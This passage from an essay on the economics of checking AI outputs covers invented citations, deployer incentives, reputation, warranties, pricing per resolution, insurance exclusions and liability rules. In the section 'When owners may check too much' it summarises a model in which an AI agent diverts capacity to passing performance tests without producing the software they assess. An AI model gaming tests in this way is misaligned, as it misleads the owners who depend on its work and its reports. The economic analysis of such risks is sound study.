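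The harm is again mostly inferred. Topaz points out that someone writing a clinical guideline may rely on evidence that doesn't exist, and one paper in his audit had 18 invented references out of 30. But a claim with an invented reference can still be true, and neither team traced an invented reference to a patient's treatment. Zhao and colleagues did measure a smaller effect, on who gets credit. Real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references, so the errors give extra credit to researchers who already have plenty. People have also sued over false AI statements about themselves, but these lawsuits can't show how common the harm is.

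### A check that other people can use

An author who looks up her own references mostly saves other people's time. Suppose she could discover in one minute that a reference doesn't exist. If she doesn't check, and 100 readers each spend three minutes looking for it, they lose five hours in total. She may lose nothing unless an editor or a rival notices.

A published check can have the same wide benefit. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for others and it is hard to charge people for using it. Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives the same answer about the sealant to 50 customers, each with $200 at stake. At an error rate of 2%, a check is worth $3.20 to each customer, so none will spend $5 on it. If one customer checked and posted the result where the others would see it, the 50 would save $160 in total, not counting any benefit to their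 neighbours. But each would rather someone else did the checking.

The $160 figure depends on all 50 customers getting the same answer. Google's system may write a new summary each time someone searches, even seconds later, so checking one person's summary may not verify the next person's. A check of the underlying fact stays useful for longer. If the customer posts that the sealant is suitable only for cold water, her note can help the next customer whatever the chatbot tells them.

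The customers also have to see the note and act on it. Topaz's team did the checking for all of biomedicine and published the results, but Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers they flagged remained uncorrected. Anyone who opens one of those papers still sees the invented reference. Correcting it takes an editor's time, while most of the benefit goes to readers.

Newspapers and other websites have funded some of this shared checking with advertising. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite. When a reader gets a fact from the summary and doesn't open the page, the publisher has paid to establish that fact but earns nothing from that reader. If enough publishers cut back on checking as a result, the summaries will have fewer reliable pages to draw on.

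### Deployers who bear part of the loss

Catalini and colleagues, who model the cost of automation as falling faster than the cost of checking, apply the same reasoning to companies that deploy AI agents. A company that checks its agents' work also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other deployers can use. It pays for all of the checking but receives only part of the benefit.

In their formula, each deployer chooses an effort *v*, and the efforts of all deployers add up to *V*. More total effort raises *s*, the share of AI work that people can afford to verify. A deployer increases its effort until

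cost of a little more effort = *ϑ* × (1 − *τ*) × *L* × (rise in *s* from a little more *V*)

*L* is the amount of work that AI agents do, and 1 − *τ* measures how far that work departs from what people wanted. These two quantities and the rise in *s* give the loss that a little more effort would prevent. *ϑ* is the fraction of that loss the deployer takes into account. The best level of effort for society takes all of it into account (*ϑ* = 1). If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, a deployer that counts only a quarter of the loss stops too early. A deployer that counts none of it makes no effort.

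The formula works if somebody charges each deployer for its tiny effect on everyone's losses, but ordinary liability makes a company pay only for harm from its own work. Catalini and colleagues assume a continuum of deployers, meaning infinitely many, each too small to affect the total. If verification helps only by raising *V*, a deployer that doubles its effort doesn't measurably reduce its own losses, so it would do no checking even if it had to pay for every loss its own agents caused.

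Suppose an hour of checking costs a deployer $50. The check prevents $80 of losses to the deployer's own customers, and what the deployer learns from it prevents $2 of losses at each of 100 other companies. If the deployer has to compensate its customers in full, it gains $30 by checking. If it has to pay only a quarter of their losses, checking saves it only $20, so it skips a check that would have prevented $280 of losses in total. But if the check would prevent only $30 of losses to its own customers, the deployer will skip it even when it has to compensate them in full, although the total benefit is $230. Liability can't correct that, so the companies would have to share the cost of the check or a government would have to subsidise it.

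Catalini and colleagues avoid the problem in a later passage by making the share of its agents' work that a firm verifies depend on the firm's own spending on verification. The firm then spends more when unverified failures cost it more or when it deploys more agents, and as little as possible when failures cost it nothing. They present this part as a sketch and leave the full treatment to a later version. The homeowner's case, with one person and one neighbour, shows without the continuum that deployers who escape most of the losses will check too little.

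### When owners may check too much

A company's checking can also affect other people through wages and prices, and this effect can work in the opposite direction. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for productive work and diverts the rest to a task the owner doesn't want, such as passing performance tests without producing the software they are meant to assess. "Verification" here means paying for safeguards, such as hidden tests, that make diversion less rewarding for the agent. It doesn't mean comparing a claim with evidence, so the results apply to fact-checking only by analogy.

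Pinter finds that, for a given amount of AI capacity, owners don't necessarily buy too little verification. An owner who buys more expects to get more useful work from the agent and to hire people at the current wage. But if all firms do the same, they compete for a fixed supply of workers, so wages rise and useful AI work earns less profit. Because the agent's objective gives some weight to profit, it then diverts more capacity than the owners expected. The owners therefore get less improvement than they paid for. If this were the only effect, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

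In the model, when agents divert more capacity, they also raise the risk of an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Each owner ignores its own small contribution to that shared risk. This is a reason for more verification, which may or may not outweigh the effect of wages.

In Pinter's numerical example, the common event would destroy half of all output. With his numbers, his formulas imply that the wage effect lowers the social value of a little more verification by about 0.006 in the model's units of welfare, while the reduction in common risk raises it by about 0.024. The owners therefore buy too little verification. Without the common risk, they would buy too much, because only the wage effect would remain.

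The result is clearer when firms can move money from AI capacity to verification. Starting from the amounts that owners would choose for themselves, a small shift gives them slightly less capacity but better control of it. These changes cancel out at first, so the agents do as much useful work as before while diverting less. This lowers the common risk and raises welfare, even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not. All firms have to make the shift together, and Pinter notes that a subsidy for verification would generally change their spending differently, so its effect has to be calculated separately.

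The two papers differ mainly in how one firm's verification affects others. For Catalini and colleagues, it produces knowledge that others can use. Their argument leaves out wages. In Pinter's model, firms don't learn from one another, and an owner bears the loss when its own agent does less useful work. Only the common risk gives owners a reason to verify too little, and rising wages counteract that reason. If wages stayed fixed, owners facing a common risk would buy too little verification in Pinter's model too.

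The wage effect could matter if firms across an economy changed how they control their agents. But a homeowner who spends ten minutes checking a data sheet doesn't affect wages, so nothing offsets her neighbour's loss when she skips the check.

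## Reputation, pricing, warranties and insurance

When a homeowner skips a check because she would bear too little of the loss, the retailer could do the check at its own expense. Without a legal duty, it will do so only if wrong answers cost it money, whether through lost customers or fees, warranty claims, or higher insurance premiums. These pressures come from the retailer's customers and insurers, so they protect people outside the contract, such as the neighbour, only indirectly.

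### Customers who might leave

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model companies that buy answers from an AI developer, check them and resell them. Customers can see the price and which AI model the seller uses, but not how much checking it does. If the AI model alone is wrong with probability *h*₀, a seller that puts in effort *e* reduces the error rate to

*h* = *h*₀ × exp(−0.7 × *e*)

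If customers buy only once, the seller doesn't check the AI's outputs. Customers can't see the checking, so they won't pay extra for it, and competition pushes the price down to the developer's fee. Sellers can still compete by choosing a more accurate AI model, but customers then get that model's error rate with no checking to reduce it.

Repeat business changes this because a customer who gets a wrong answer leaves for good. The seller will check if

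cost of checking ≤ *δ* × (*h*₀ − *h*) × value of keeping the customer

Here *δ* is the weight the seller gives to the next sale compared with this one. The price has to include a markup, since a seller that makes no profit on a customer loses nothing when she leaves.

In the paper's numerical example, *δ* is 0.95 and effort costs *e*²/8. If we treat the units as dollars, low-stakes customers gain $1 from a right answer and lose $1.50 from a wrong one, while high-stakes customers gain $3 and lose $10. The seller can use a cheap AI model that costs 5 cents an answer and is wrong 20% of the time, or a better one that costs 30 cents and is wrong 13% of the time.

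Suppose the seller uses the cheap model and an effort of 1.97. Checking costs 49 cents an answer and is worthwhile only if the price is at least 87 cents, which includes a 33-cent markup. Future markups make each customer worth about $3.41. Checking cuts the chance of losing a customer by 15 percentage points, which is worth 0.95 × 0.15 × $3.41, or about 49 cents, just enough to cover the cost of checking.

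Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that effort rises with the share of high-stakes customers, because each seller offers everyone the same contract and competition favours the contract that is best for customers on average. They conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get more checking and higher prices. In their example, effort levels off at about 1.97, where they say the error rate falls below 2%. But at that effort, their formula gives an error rate of 5.0% for the cheap model and 3.3% for the better one. Reaching 2% would take an effort of about 3.3 with the cheap model or 2.7 with the better one.

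Effort seems to level off because low-stakes customers won't pay for more. With the cheap model and an effort of 1.97, the service is worth 87 cents to them, almost exactly its price. With the better model, the same effort would require a price of $1.21, and even a right answer is worth only $1 to them. A seller that wants to keep them therefore can't offer the 3.3% error rate. The paper's formulas imply these limits:

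| Customers and AI model | Effort | Wrong answers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, cheap model | 1.98 | 5.0% | $0.87 |
| Everyone, better model | 1.46 | 4.7% | $0.88 |
| High-stakes customers only, better model | 1.91 | 3.4% | $1.17 |

The first two rows give the most effort that low-stakes customers will pay for, and the last row gives the effort best for high-stakes customers. Iyidogan and Ozkes calculate that sellers switch to the better model once high-stakes customers make up about 26% of the market. But the switch barely reduces errors if the seller must also keep its low-stakes customers.

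Even 5% is probably optimistic, because the condition for checking compares full effort only with no effort. A seller that charges 87 cents could cut its effort from 1.97 to 1.15, which would raise the error rate to 9%. This would save 32 cents an answer, while the greater risk of losing the customer would cost only about 13 cents. Repeat business still gives the seller a reason to do some checking, but less than the example suggests.

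### Errors that customers don't notice

The model also assumes that customers notice every wrong answer. This is reasonable for a spreadsheet macro that fails when someone runs it, but not for a credence good such as a legal memorandum. The homeowner whose pipe leaks weeks later may also blame the plumber instead of the wrong answer.

Suppose customers notice only one error in ten. To make an effort of 1.97 worthwhile with the cheap model, each customer would have to be worth about $34 to the seller instead of $3.41, so the price would have to rise from 87 cents to $2.40. Even a high-stakes customer would value the service at only $2.35 at that error rate, so nobody would buy it. If customers never notice errors, the seller makes no effort, just as when they buy only once.

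This weakens the prediction about law and medicine, where customers have more reason to pay for checking but often can't tell whether it was done.

In the model, a seller loses only the customer who got the wrong answer, and new customers know nothing about it. Reputation may work better in practice because new customers can learn of the error from reviews and news reports. Published tests, such as those by Artificial Analysis, can also help people identify an inaccurate AI model when they couldn't have judged its answers themselves. These tests don't show how carefully a particular retailer checks its chatbot's answers about sealants.

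### Warranties

The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that sellers can use warranties to show buyers that their products are good. Suppose two companies sell advice about sealants, and one is wrong 2% of the time and the other 10%, but customers can't tell them apart. Paying $200 for every wrong answer would cost the first company an average of $4 an answer and the second $20. If the first charges $6 for an answer with this warranty, the second can't match the offer without losing an average of $14 an answer. Customers can therefore infer which company is more accurate without testing either. The warranty also gives the seller a reason to check its answers, because it has to pay for the wrong ones.

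However, a full warranty leaves the customer with little reason to be careful. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed this problem in 1985. The seller and the customer can both affect whether the product fails, and neither can observe the other's care, so there is moral hazard on both sides.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs $200, for an average loss of $10. Half the errors come from outdated data sheets, and the retailer could prevent them by spending $3 an answer. The other half occur because customers leave out a detail, such as the water temperature, and a customer could prevent them by taking $3 worth of care. If both take care, the total cost is $6. But the result depends on how much of the loss the warranty covers:

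| Share of loss covered | Retailer takes care | Customer takes care | Total cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | $8 |
| Half | No | No | $10 |
| All | Yes | No | $8 |

A half warranty is the worst of these because each side would have to spend $3 to save itself $2.50, so neither takes care. If each side can choose how much care to take, as in Cooper and Ross's analysis, a partial warranty can lead both to take some care, but still too little.

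The retailer could solve the problem by covering only errors that come from its own data sheets. But someone would then have to find out what caused each error, which may cost more than the warranty is worth.

Credence goods are a problem for warranties too, because customers can't claim for errors they never discover. If customers notice one error in ten, the company that is wrong 10% of the time pays out an average of only $2 an answer on the $200 warranty. It could then offer the same warranty as its more accurate rival, charge $6, and still cover the payouts.

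### What Anthropic promises its customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not warrant that outputs are accurate. They apply to businesses that use Anthropic's models, including in products for their own customers. Each business must decide whether outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. It must also tell its users to check factual claims independently before relying on them. If the retailer's chatbot ran on one of these models, Anthropic would leave the checking to the retailer, which would have to tell the homeowner to check the chatbot's factual claims.

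Anthropic's terms also limit what a business can recover from the company. They exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap most other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a retailer that spent $3,000 on the service over that period and faced $50,000 in claims over bad advice could recover at most $3,000 from Anthropic, and only if it had grounds for a claim.

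Intellectual property is an exception. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its services or outputs infringes intellectual property rights, and to pay any resulting judgment. The cap doesn't apply to this promise, but the promise excludes some claims, such as those arising from the customer's changes to an output. The difference makes some sense in light of Cooper and Ross's argument, because a customer can do a good deal to check an answer but has no control over the data Anthropic trained its models on. Anthropic may also have found that businesses wouldn't buy without protection from copyright suits.

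Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly tell people not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them. They cap Anthropic's total liability at the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the previous six months, which is $120 for someone who pays $20 a month. The user also agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from claims arising from her use of the service. If she acted on advice from the service and a neighbour sued Anthropic over it, Anthropic could therefore ask her to pay. The terms acknowledge that some jurisdictions don't allow all of these limits.

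Such a disclaimer is nearly useless as a signal of quality because it covers accurate and inaccurate models alike. Following it would also require more checking than most answers justify. Since few people check that much, the disclaimer probably does more to determine who bears the loss than to prevent it.

### Paying for each successful answer

Some sellers charge only when their AI succeeds, which gives them a reason to make it work, but somebody has to decide what counts as success. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 when its customer-service chatbot, Fin, resolves a conversation. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that this includes "assumed resolutions", in which the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. A conversation can therefore count as resolved even if the customer left in frustration. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin passes the conversation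 to a person because the customer asked for one or seemed frustrated.

For companies that use Fin with another firm's help-desk software, 24 hours of silence counts as a resolution, according to Fin's pricing page. The base plan costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, and each additional one costs $0.99.

Suppose a retailer pays Intercom $0.99 for each resolution, and Fin answers 1,000 customers in a month. Fifty of the answers are wrong, but only ten of those customers notice in time to ask for more help. The other 990 customers leave satisfied or say nothing, so the retailer pays for 990 resolutions, including $39.60 for the 40 unnoticed errors. Intercom would earn another $9.90 by correcting the ten errors that customers noticed, but nothing more by correcting the 40 that customers are about to act on.

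The retailer could look for the unnoticed errors itself. Comparing each of the 990 conversations with the data sheets would cost $495, at one minute per conversation and $30 an hour. The retailer might do this to protect its customers, but not to save $39.60. When a conversation counts as a success unless the customer objects, any checking is left to the customer.

Intercom removes the charge if a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The retailer therefore doesn't pay if the homeowner returns to the chat when her pipe leaks, but it still pays if she phones the shop or calls a plumber instead.

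The rival company Zendesk does some of the checking itself. After 72 hours without a reply, it uses a language model to check whether the conversation met the customer's request. Under the pricing tiers Zendesk introduced in May 2026, for which it tells businesses to ask its sales team for prices, conversations that fail this test don't count against the allowance a business has paid for. Businesses can see how Zendesk classified each conversation and why, so they can audit a bill they doubt, but they have to spend their own time doing so.

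Zendesk describes every resolution it charges for as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model". But Zendesk supplies this model and earns more when the model approves more conversations. The model also evaluates the text of the conversation, which may contain no evidence of whether the answer was true. If the homeowner thanks the chatbot for recommending the wrong sealant, the conversation will look like a success. This test can catch unanswered questions and obvious frustration, but it isn't verification in the sense used here.

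Even with a perfect count of successes, the seller would lose little from a wrong answer. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of the errors, a seller that loses $0.99 for each wrong answer gains at most 4 cents per answer checked. That could pay for an automated check like the one in the cardiology study, but not for a person to check the answer. The homeowner loses $200 when the answer is wrong, about 200 times as much as the seller.

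### A cheap check before an expensive one

A business that pays by result can also judge the results itself, but judging them all thoroughly may cost more than it saves. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues give the example of a business that buys AI-written code. The business can compile the code first, which costs almost nothing, and then decide whether to pay a programmer to inspect it.

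*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out when a second check is worth paying for. It focuses mainly on moral hazard on the seller's side, since a company that promises its best AI model could secretly use a cheaper one. In the paper's contracts, the buyer commits in advance to which results of the first check will lead to a second, and how much it will pay in each case.

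An inspection can cost as much as the buyer stands to gain from good work. In one example, good work costs the seller $1 more than bad work and is worth $2 to the buyer, while bad work is worth nothing. The first check reveals nothing, and an inspection costs $1. To get good work, the buyer must pay $1 for the inspection and $1 to the seller, which leaves no gain. If the buyer could trust the seller, the work would create $1 of value.

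In theory, random inspections solve this problem. The buyer could inspect one job in ten and pay $10 if the work is good. The seller would still expect $1 a job, but inspections would cost only 10 cents a job on average. Inspecting one job in 100 and paying $100 would reduce that to a cent. Saig and colleagues prove that the buyer can always cut its costs further this way, so no contract is best, but they consider the extreme versions impractical. Few sellers would work for a tiny chance of an enormous payment, and the buyer might not be able to afford it. In a more realistic contract, an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it.

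Saig and colleagues tested the idea on answers to 805 prompts from three of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive check compared the answer with GPT-4's, at the cost of having people make the comparison. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that wins the comparison and $0.03 for each long answer. This leads the seller to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, and gives the buyer an average gain of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without a second stage.

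Length is a useful clue here because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. But the seller in the model can choose only which AI to use, while a real seller that knew the rule could tell the cheaper AI to be brief. The gain also depends on assuming that an answer that wins the comparison is worth $2. And people may prefer a well-written false answer to a clumsy true one, so the expensive check may not show which answer is right.

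The researchers also tested contracts for AI-written code, in which the buyer runs two software tests and can then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, the best policy is to run the extra ones if the code passes both initial tests. When tests cost more, the buyer should run the extra ones only if the code fails both, and when they cost more still, it shouldn't run them at all. When the researchers let the number of tests vary, three followed by an optional 17 worked best. Whether a result justifies further inspection therefore depends on what the inspection costs and how often a good seller would produce that result, not simply on whether it looks suspicious.

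### Insurers exclude AI losses

A deployer that can't get a warranty from a developer might turn to an insurer. If the neighbour claims against the retailer for his ceiling, for example, the retailer's general liability insurance might pay, because it covers damage to other people's property. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that such policies used to cover many AI losses simply because they didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI".

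This is changing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. An insurer that had added it to the retailer's policy could refuse to pay for the ceiling. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed by April to adopt these forms or their own equivalents. By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states. The review counted filing records rather than policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

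Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a split market with no clear standard for cover, and warns that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes.

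Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one AI fault can affect many customers at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system that lets through a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim each year. If their faults are independent, it will pay about $1 million a year and rarely face more than 20 claims. If all the businesses use the same AI model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $100 million about once a century. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Insurers also have few past losses from which to estimate the chance of a claim.

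Twenty years ago, insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and then built a large market in separate cyber insurance. Lyons sees the same pattern with AI, but Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no "admitted" product, meaning one from an insurer licensed by the state, was available to replace the cover that the exclusions remove. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it.

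### Whether insurance rewards checking

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a deployer's incentive to check AI outputs. Suppose a retailer's chatbot causes $100,000 in claims a year, and spending $30,000 on checking would prevent $60,000 of them. Without insurance, checking would leave the retailer $30,000 better off. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the insurer would get the $60,000 saving, so the retailer would have no reason to pay for checking. If the insurer cut the premium by $50,000 for retailers that check, checking would leave the retailer $20,000 better off and the insurer $10,000 better off.

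The insurer could instead make the retailer pay part of each claim. If the retailer had to pay 60%, checking would save it $36,000, which is more than the checking costs. This works even if the insurer can't observe the checking, but it leaves the retailer with much of the risk it wanted to insure.

An exclusion makes the retailer bear the whole loss, so in principle it restores the full incentive to check. But this works only if the retailer knows about the exclusion, and Kenneally says many companies don't know they have lost cover. A retailer that doesn't know would check as little as if it were insured and then have to pay the claims itself. A very small retailer may also check too little if it would go bankrupt long before paying $100,000, and its victims might then get nothing.

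Rosanes explains that CG 40 47 lets an insurer refuse a claim because of its connection to generative AI. A retailer that checks every answer against the data sheet therefore loses the same cover as one that checks nothing. The exclusion gives both a reason to use less AI, or to leave its role out of their records. Leaving it out would make errors harder to trace.

It is unclear how far premiums for AI-specific policies depend on verification. To offer a fair discount, an insurer has to know how much a particular kind of checking reduces claims, but there is little loss history to show this. The security checklists insurers use for cyber policies may not help much. Kenneally says standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents, though she has a commercial interest in a new method.

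An insurer could estimate the error rate of a retailer's chatbot by testing it. If 2% of the answers were wrong, asking 1,000 questions would turn up about 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate. The insurer would have to pay someone to mark the answers, and repeat the test whenever the retailer changed its AI model. It would also need to know what the errors cost, because the test would count a wrong opening time the same as a wrong temperature limit.

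Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete increasingly on their ability to price, insure and warrant what their AI does, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A company with good records of its errors could charge more for answers it warrants, and would have a strong reason to check them. The price would have to be much higher than the $0.99 an answer that Intercom charges today. At that price, a seller that paid the homeowner's $200 loss for each wrong answer would lose money if more than about one answer in 200 were wrong, even with no other costs.

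## Which party can prevent the error most cheaply

A retailer that warrants its chatbot's answers agrees to bear the loss when one is wrong. The law can put that loss on the retailer without its agreement, and can also protect the neighbour, who has no contract with anyone involved. Economists who study such rules ask who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, and whether making that party pay would lead it to prevent similar losses.

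### Bargaining over a check

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will prevent a loss whenever that is worth the expense, whoever is legally responsible. At a 2% error rate, the homeowner's $5 check saves her an average of $3.20 and her neighbour $12.80. If she is liable for damage to his ceiling, she will check because doing so saves her the whole $16. If she isn't, he can offer her $3 to check, and both are better off.

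The neighbour can't make that offer, because he doesn't know the answer exists. Even if he did, agreeing on terms and confirming that she had checked might take more than $12.80 worth of his time. Bargaining gets harder as the number of victims grows. If 800 people stood to lose $1 each, the check would be worth 1.6 cents to each of them, and each would rather let the others pay. Sometimes nobody knows who the victims will be, so a doctor who will rely next year on a paper with an invented reference can't bargain with its author today.

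A producer and its business customers already have a contract, so they can bargain more easily. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply Coase's argument to AI providers and users. They suggest that the two should divide the risk by contract, but that legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable for what. The contract can settle which of them ultimately pays a harmed neighbour, but the neighbour has no say in it.

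### The cheapest cost avoider

When bargaining is too expensive, the party that first bears a loss will probably go on bearing it, so it matters which party the law chooses. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi examined this choice in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman's *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents* ranks as the most important book on accident law in fifty years. According to the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, his idea is that the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply should sometimes pay to prevent it. Lawyers call this party, which need not be the one that made the mistake, the cheapest cost avoider.

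Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, notes that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone by taking one fixed precaution. Feldman and Frost analyse liability rules under the same assumption in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*. Checking an answer fits it fairly closely, since the homeowner either opens the data sheet or doesn't. But a check can miss an error, and the retailer and the homeowner may each catch errors that the other can't.

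### The case for charging the producer

The usual argument for making the producer pay begins with the producer's better knowledge of the errors. A retailer can check 1,000 of its chatbot's answers and find that most of the errors concern temperature limits, while a customer who has asked four questions can't see that pattern. Gabison and Xian add that users who do spot a defect may be unable to change the system. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, argue that control shifts from users to producers as AI systems become more autonomous, and that producers should therefore bear more of the liability.

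This doesn't settle which producer should pay. The developer knows how its model tends to fail, but the retailer has the data sheet. Buiten and colleagues suggest that where either party could prevent the error by taking care, the law could simply make one of them liable. If the other could prevent it more cheaply, the two could shift the liability by contract.

The producer's check can also serve many users. Suppose the retailer shows the same answer to 1,000 customers. It could check the answer for $300, or each customer could check it for $5. Now compare a one-off answer about a customer's own affairs, such as whether she can deduct the cost of a new boiler from the rent she earns on a flat. She has the papers and can check for $5, while the deployer would have to obtain and read them, at a cost of $30. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors and each user stands to lose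 $200, the average total costs are:

| | Users bear the losses | Deployer bears the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer shown to 1,000 people | $7,000 | $2,300 |
| One answer about a user's own affairs | $7 | $10 |

When users bear the losses, each spends $5 on a check and still loses an average of $2 to errors that the check misses. When the deployer bears them, it spends $300 to check the shared answer and pays $2,000 for missed errors. Its single check is cheaper than the users' separate checks once more than 60 people see the answer. For the one-off answer, a check would cost the deployer $30 and save it $8, so it doesn't check and pays an average of $10 in compensation. The customer has no reason to check either, because she knows she will be compensated.

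If the chatbot words the shared answer differently for each customer, the retailer must also compare every version with the verified fact. Comparing 1,000 versions automatically at 10 cents each would add only $100, but it might miss some discrepancies.

The last part of the argument is that the producer can spread the cost through its prices. Calabresi wanted the price of a risky activity to reflect the accidents it causes. The retailer's $2,300 comes to $2.30 a customer, less than the $7 each would otherwise bear. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains the advantage with restaurants. Diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning eat out too often unless restaurants must pay for the illness and include that cost in meal prices.

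Even customers who know the average risk won't pay extra for checking they can't see, just as diners won't pay more for hygiene when they can't tell which restaurants are cleaner. Prices are also a poor way to spread the cost when the answer is free to the user, as it is on a search page, so the deployer has to pay from its advertising income or show fewer answers. Gabison and Xian also note that AI providers can't foresee how customers will use their systems, which makes the risk hard to price.

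### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a deployer pays for the harm its answers cause however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Let *x* be what it spends on care for each answer, *p*(*x*) the chance of harm and *h* the size of the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

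A strictly liable deployer pays for both its care and the expected harm from errors, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. A court that applies negligence can require the same level. The deployer will then meet the standard, because falling slightly short would make it liable for the whole harm, and it gains nothing by doing more. In Shavell's basic model, both rules therefore lead to the right amount of care.

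Under strict liability, a court needs to establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also work out how much checking was worth doing and how much the deployer did. A negligence standard can't cover care that the court can't observe, such as how attentively a reviewer reads, so a deployer can neglect that care without penalty. A strictly liable deployer bears the consequences of such neglect because it pays for every error that gets through. Negligence can also lead a deployer to check too much, to protect itself in case the court underestimates its care.

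According to a summary of his article *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo considers efficiency an impossible goal for accident law and prefers strict liability partly because it spares courts from having to identify the cheaper cost avoider. But someone still has to decide whom to hold strictly liable, and the tax question shows that the producer can be the wrong choice.

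A negligence rule can also lead a retailer to sell too many answers. Suppose an answer is worth $2.50 to customers, and they pay that much for it. The retailer spends $1 checking each answer, as the law requires, and the remaining errors cause other people an average of $2 of harm per answer. Under negligence, the retailer makes $1.50 an answer and keeps selling, although each answer costs society 50 cents more than it is worth. Under strict liability, it would lose 50 cents an answer and stop. Similarly, in Shavell's 1980 article, taxi drivers who take proper care carry too many passengers because their fares leave out the harm to pedestrians.

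Buiten and colleagues show how a negligence rule could deal with a single failure that harms many people at once. Suppose good care would leave a 1% chance of a €1 million loss, but the company's poor care leaves a 5% chance. Poor care accounts for four-fifths of the risk, so the company should pay €800,000 if the failure happens. This gives it the same incentive to take good care as paying the full €1 million under strict liability. But a court is very unlikely to be able to estimate both probabilities for a rare event, so Buiten and colleagues prefer strict liability in such cases.

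Buiten (2024), in *Product liability for defective AI*, considers what should count as a defect when even a well-made AI system sometimes errs. Buiten proposes a standard based on how much control the producer and the user each have over the risk, and how aware of it each is. In an earlier draft, posted in 2023, Buiten also says that courts will have to decide what failure rate is acceptable and how closely users must monitor the system.

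### Objections to making producers pay

Users often know things the producer doesn't, as the customer with the tax question does. That is a reason to leave some losses with users, but a producer can also ask for the information it lacks. If the retailer's chatbot asks whether the pipe carries hot or cold water before recommending a sealant, the homeowner can answer in a few seconds. A retailer that has to pay for wrong recommendations has a good reason to add that question.

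Users may also grow careless once they expect compensation. This matters little where they wouldn't have checked anyway, and browsing records suggest that few people open the sources behind an AI answer. The neighbour couldn't have checked, so compensating people in his position doesn't make them less careful. Where users' care does matter, the law can make compensation depend on how careful they were.

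Some producers are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up has assets of $200,000, and its medical chatbot has a 3% chance of causing $1 million of harm. A $5,000 check would cut that chance to 1%, preventing $20,000 of harm on average. But the start-up can lose only what it owns, so under strict liability the check would reduce its expected loss by only about $4,000, and it would skip the check. Negligence works better in this example because the start-up escapes liability altogether if it checks, so spending $5,000 avoids an expected loss of $6,000. If it had only $100,000, it would skip the check under either rule.

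Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer charges less when the start-up checks. A fair premium would be $30,000 without the check and $10,000 with it, so the start-up would spend the $5,000 on checking. Shavell describes two other remedies. The law can require a minimum level of assets, which also shuts out small firms whose services would be worth the risk. The law can also hold a richer company responsible if that company has some control over the risk. A developer that supplies the start-up's model might qualify, and it could then insist on tests before the chatbot goes live.

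The hardest objection is that producers may withhold useful answers because they earn little from them. Suppose an answer is worth $10 to a customer and earns the retailer 50 cents, while the errors that remain after checking cause an average of $2 of harm. A strictly liable retailer loses an average of $1.50 per answer and removes the chatbot, although the answers are worth an average of $8 more than the harm they cause. If customers can pay, the retailer can charge them another $1.50 instead. But they may be used to getting answers free, and some of the benefit may go to people who aren't customers, such as the patients of a nurse who looks up a drug.

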